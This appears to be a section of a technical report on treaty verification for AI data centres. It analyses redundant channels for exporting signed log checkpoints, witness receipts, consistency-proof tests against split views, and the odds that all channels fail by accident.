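A legal order, a filter or a jammer can each stop one route out of the country, so a treaty site needs several routes that fail in different ways.

| Channel | Delay | Capacity | Consent it needs | How the host could stop it | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Seconds | Megabits per second | An export permission from the host | Filter the packets or cut the line | The gap, but not its cause |
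| Licensed satellite link | Seconds | 2,400 bits per second or more | A licence from the host and the operator's cooperation | Jam or cover the antenna, cut its power, withdraw the licence | The gap, and the cause if the host withdraws the licence |
| Embassy | Hours | A few kilobytes per printed page | Diplomatic relations and access to the site's checkpoints | Turn the visitor away, close the road, expel staff | Yes, the same day |
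| Inspector-carried media | Days | Gigabytes | Entry rights and permission to take the media out | Refuse a visa, entry or the removal of the media | Yes, at once |

The slower channels are harder to stop quietly, because an official has to refuse someone in person. They don't necessarily carry less data, since a 128-gigabyte memory card that leaves once a week averages 1.7 megabits per second, about 700 times the rate of the slow satellite link.

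An embassy with its own transmitter can be faster than the table suggests. *DPRK-ARQ Protocol*, a page by radio hobbyists, decodes a short-wave link on which a hub in Moscow calls a North Korean embassy. A 208-byte checkpoint would take about three seconds on such a link, assuming a rate of 600 bits per second. But the embassy would need the host government's consent for the transmitter.

A host that cuts the network can also cite the ITU constitution. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether, provided it immediately notifies the other members. The parties to an AI treaty could agree to treat checkpoints as government telecommunications. Article 34 does not mention these, and Article 41 gives them priority where practicable.

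### Four channels for one site

Suppose a data centre logs 1,200 entries an hour, using dummy entries to fill quiet periods. A sealed device that stores its last root signs a checkpoint every 10 minutes, even when no channel is working. The site sends every checkpoint over the ordinary network and also sends the one signed on the hour through a slow satellite terminal. An embassy attaché collects a printout at the gate every day at noon. An inspector visits every Monday at noon.

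All these figures are assumptions. With ML-DSA-44 signatures, each day the network would carry about 480 kilobytes of checkpoints and the satellite terminal would transmit for about four and a half minutes.

| What the host blocks | Longest normal gap | Entries exposed at most | What the host must openly refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 200 | Nothing |
| Network | 1 hour | 1,200 | Nothing at first, then a prompt repair or an inspection of the line |
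| Network and satellite | 1 day | 28,800 | The licence, or a technician's visit to the terminal |
| Network, satellite and embassy | 1 week | 201,600 | A sheet of paper for a diplomat |
| All four | No limit | All new entries | Entry for the inspector |

The gaps are slightly longer in practice. If the host takes five minutes to check each message for hidden content, the oldest unprotected entry can be 15 minutes old even when everything works. If the attaché needs three hours to drive back, the oldest unprotected entry can be 27 hours old by the time the next printout reaches the embassy.

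To get 72 hours without a witness, say from 12:05 on Tuesday to 12:05 on Friday, the host has to stop 432 network checkpoints, 72 satellite checkpoints and three visits by the attaché. One filter and one jammer can block all the network and satellite checkpoints. The visits are harder to stop, because someone at the site has to refuse to give the attaché a page of numbers on three consecutive days. Even then, without the signing key, the host can only hide the new entries.

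A patient host would remove the slow channels first, when nothing seems to be at stake. It could expel the attaché in March over an unrelated spying dispute, find fault with the inspectors' visas in May, and cut the two electronic links in June. Each step would look minor. The treaty should therefore require any lost channel to be replaced within a few days, and the remaining ones to be used more often until then. If the attaché has to leave, for example, the inspector could come daily.

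The network channel can also be made harder to block. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft on how web users could compare certificate logs, recommends sending the comparison data inside connections that already carry ordinary browsing, so that an attacker can't easily block the data without disrupting the browsing. A data centre could likewise send checkpoints inside the encrypted connections that serve its foreign customers. A host government that controlled only the wires would have to cut off those customers to block the checkpoints. One that also gave orders to the operator could have the checkpoints removed before encryption.

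### Receipts that go back to the site

A site that sends a checkpoint does not automatically know whether it arrived. Nordberg and colleagues consider an attacker who fully controls a user's connection for a time, and note that a confirmation from the recipient shows that a message got through. Without one, the attacker can drop the message while the sender believes it arrived.

A witness's cosignature can serve as the receipt. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires the witness to include the time. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the signature also means that the witness had seen no larger version of the log by then. In the design, a receipt would work like this:

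```
12:10    the site sends a checkpoint
12:16    a witness abroad checks it and returns a cosignature with the time
12:17    the site checks the cosignature and adds it to the log as an entry
12:20    the next checkpoint covers the receipt
```

The site can check the receipt offline with the witness's public key. Once the 12:20 checkpoint has left the country, the host can't remove the receipt from the log unnoticed.

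After an outage, inspectors can compare the receipts on site with the verifier's records:

| Verifier has the checkpoint | Site has the receipt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The channel worked in both directions |
| Yes | No | The receipt got lost or the host blocked it |
| No | No | The checkpoint never left the site or did not arrive |
| No | Yes | The witness did not pass it on, lost it, or no longer controls its key |

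The last case matters because it clears the host. Without receipts, a careless or dishonest witness could lose a checkpoint and let the host take the blame.

The site can also use receipts to work out what to send again. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes seismic data software in which the receiving centre periodically reports which pieces of data have arrived, and the station resends any that are missing. A treaty site could also send a checkpoint by satellite as soon as a network receipt is late, instead of waiting for the full hour. The receipts have to be signed, because otherwise the host could forge them and stop the site from trying again.

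The time on a receipt is only as reliable as the witness. Sigsum (2021) illustrates this with two people who must sign a document on the date written on it. One forgets and signs two weeks later, and nobody can tell from the document. Requiring receipts from several witnesses, under the same quorum rule that prevents split views, makes a false time harder to arrange.

A participant in the Sigsum discussion also suggested labelling each witness's key to show whether the witness checks consistency, freshness or both. This would suit the embassy. If its printout arrives three hours late, the embassy can confirm that the log has only grown, but not that the checkpoint is recent.

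A host may worry that receipts could carry hidden commands to the verifier's equipment, or that the channel bringing them in could also carry data out. Cankaya proposes a one-way optical link for the verifier's audit requests, with a laser but no receiver at the sending end and no light source at the receiving end. The same kind of link could bring in receipts. It would not stop a hidden command, so the equipment that reads the receipts should have no control over the AI chips.

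### Comparing checkpoints from different channels

In this schedule, every checkpoint sent on a slow channel also goes out on the faster ones. The Monday noon checkpoint leaves over the network, by satellite, with the attaché and with the inspector. All four copies should have the same root, so the verifier can compare the 32-byte roots without asking the site for a consistency proof.

If the copies differ, someone has used the signing key to create a split view. Comparing arrival times can also reveal a delay. If the host holds back every network checkpoint for six hours, the satellite copy of the noon checkpoint arrives just after 12:05 and the network copy at 18:05. To hide this difference, the host would have to delay the satellite terminal as well. The attaché could still detect the delay, because the printout at the gate would be six hours newer than anything the witnesses had received.

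The verifier has to keep every checkpoint for this to work. The witness protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest one, and by the time the attaché's printout reaches the embassy, a witness on the network will have replaced the printed checkpoint with a newer one. A year of ten-minute checkpoints with ML-DSA-44 signatures takes up about 177 megabytes, so nobody needs to delete any to save space. Nordberg and colleagues also recommend keeping recent checkpoints to guard against what they call flushing attacks. The attacker poses as an ordinary participant, collects the incriminating checkpoint and hopes that the holder will then delete it, believing it has been shared.

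### Carrying a checkpoint in

Comparing two conflicting roots exposes a split view, and this can be done inside the country as well as abroad. An inspector can therefore take the latest checkpoint received outside the country to the site and demand a consistency proof on the spot.

Suppose a host that holds the signing key has exported a checkpoint for four entries, E1 to E4. It then realizes that E3 and E4 reveal a forbidden run. It replaces them with X3 and X4 in the copy it shows to inspectors, and carries on with a fifth entry, E5. An inspector who arrives with nothing sees a well-formed log with a valid signature. An inspector who brings the exported root, R4, can test it:

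```
The outside's root for four entries     R4  = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)      with E3 and E4 in Q
The site's root for four entries        S4  = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q')     with X3 and X4 in Q'
The site's root for five entries        S5  = H(1 ‖ S4 ‖ F)     where F = H(0 ‖ E5)
What the inspector calculates           R5  = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ F)
```

For an honest log, the proof is F alone, and the inspector's result matches the root on the site's latest checkpoint. Here R5 differs from S5 because R4 differs from S4. The host can offer other hashes instead of F, but it can't find any that lead from R4 to S5 without breaking the hash function.

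The inspector could also take S5 out of the country and let the verifier make the same comparison, but the host would then have several days to seize the memory card or delay the inspector's departure. When the inspector brings R4 in, the test takes place before the host knows that anything has gone wrong.

For web logs, Nordberg and colleagues likewise recommend collecting each view of the log and demanding a consistency proof, which a split log cannot produce. They acknowledge that, from a distance, the failure "may be indistinguishable from a network error". At the site, the host cannot blame the network, but it can still claim that its computer has crashed, so the treaty should set a deadline, perhaps one hour, and require a spare machine.

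A missing proof convinces the inspector, but other governments might want more evidence. The inspector could also copy the hashes of all the entries, which would take up 336 megabytes after a year. With random values in the entries, the hashes would reveal nothing about what the entries contain. Anyone can use these hashes to recalculate S5, which the site has signed, and then S4. The verifier already has R4, signed with the same key. Because S4 differs from R4, the two signatures prove that the key's holder committed to different versions of the first four entries.

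This test also protects resident inspectors from an outdated view of the log. In the attack Sigsum describes, the witnesses have cosigned six successive checkpoints, but a monitor has received only the first three. One participant said the attacker has an advantage because only the log distributes checkpoints. A colleague who arrives from abroad with the sixth checkpoint removes that advantage, because that checkpoint covers more entries than the newest one the residents have seen.

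The host could confiscate the inspector's copy at the border, but a root is only 64 hexadecimal digits and isn't secret, so the inspector can get it again at an embassy or from a foreign radio broadcast. A checkpoint from Sunday noon can't expose a change to entries from Monday morning, so the inspector should pick up the newest one available shortly before entering the site.

### How often all channels would fail by accident

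The network, satellite and embassy channels should each deliver at least one checkpoint a day. Suppose each works on 98 percent of days and they fail independently. The chance that all three fail on the same day is

```
0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008
```

All three would go silent by accident on 8 days in a million, or about once in 340 years, so an accident would be a poor explanation if they did.

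The result changes if the channels share a weakness. Suppose a power cut stops the site's equipment on one day in 1,000, so that it can neither transmit nor print:

```
0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.001008
```

All three channels now fail together about once every 2.7 years, 126 times as often as before. The power cut causes almost all of these failures, so making the individual channels more reliable would hardly reduce them.

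The last column gives the chance that the host is responsible when all three channels are silent. It assumes that the host would deliberately silence all three on one day in ten years.

| Assumptions about the channels | Accidental silence of all three | Chance that the host did it |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on 98 percent of days, independently | Once in 340 years | 97 percent |
| Each works on 95 percent of days, independently | Once in 22 years | 69 percent |
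| 98 percent, plus a power cut on one day in 1,000 | Once in 2.7 years | 21 percent |
| The same, with batteries that cover nine out of ten power cuts | Once in 25 years | 72 percent |

The 98 percent is the CTBTO's availability target for seismic and similar stations. Sid Ahmed found in *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* that only about 73 percent of primary seismic stations met it, a share that had been stable since 2013. Over 90 percent of the stations that measure low-frequency sound met it in 2022. Since quite a few stations miss the target, the 95 percent row is a reasonable precaution for a new treaty.

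Power was among the main equipment problems at these stations, which supports treating it as a shared cause. Sid Ahmed also lists a "host country" category, which contains few failures, but these caused a lot of data loss because non-technical problems often take long discussions to resolve. At a treaty site, such a dispute could affect several channels at once, for example by delaying both a spare part for the satellite terminal and an inspector's visa.

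The sealed signing device is another shared weakness, because every channel carries its checkpoints. If it breaks down on one day in 1,000, that has the same effect as the power cut. A second sealed device that signs the same log would reduce the risk, provided a software update can't disable both at once. The Russian stations that went silent in 2019 also raised the question of a shared cause.

The verifier can't tell from abroad whether a power cut has stopped the whole site or only the monitoring equipment. A battery-powered sensor on the site's main supply could record which happened, and inspectors could read it on their next visit.

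### False entries, missing entries and an open shutdown

Adding channels does not make the log entries true. Suppose someone tampers with a power meter so that it reports half the real consumption. The sealed device signs the false readings, all four channels deliver the same root, and every consistency proof passes. The log does commit the host to those readings, so if inspectors later find a utility bill for twice as much electricity, the host can't change the old entries to match it. But inspectors need outside evidence like that bill to detect the tampering.

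Activity that never enters the log needs different checks. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose can control only what passes through them. Cankaya's broader design therefore also continuously monitors the cabling, the site's perimeter and everyone who enters. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers, which could carry data past the taps.

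Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power consumption with what its declared chips should use. For example, if 10,000 declared chips need 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling, the site should draw 12 megawatts. A reading of 15 megawatts would leave enough unexplained power for another 2,500 chips. But if the estimate is accurate to only 2 percent, 200 extra chips could go unnoticed. The method also can't show whether declared chips are doing undeclared work, because that uses about the same power as declared work. Inspectors can count the chips and check their identifiers, but only in buildings they know about.

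A host can also shut down every channel openly. In March 2015, Watson Ladd objected on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that a proposed gossip scheme would not detect an attacker who could consistently redirect a user to a false server. Someone who replied conceded that an attacker who could isolate a user forever would win, and called such an attacker "exceptionally difficult to defend against". A data centre faces such an attacker if its host does not care about appearing compliant.

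If that host cuts every channel at 12:09, the verifier still has the noon checkpoint and can hold the host to every entry up to then. It has no record of what the chips do after noon.
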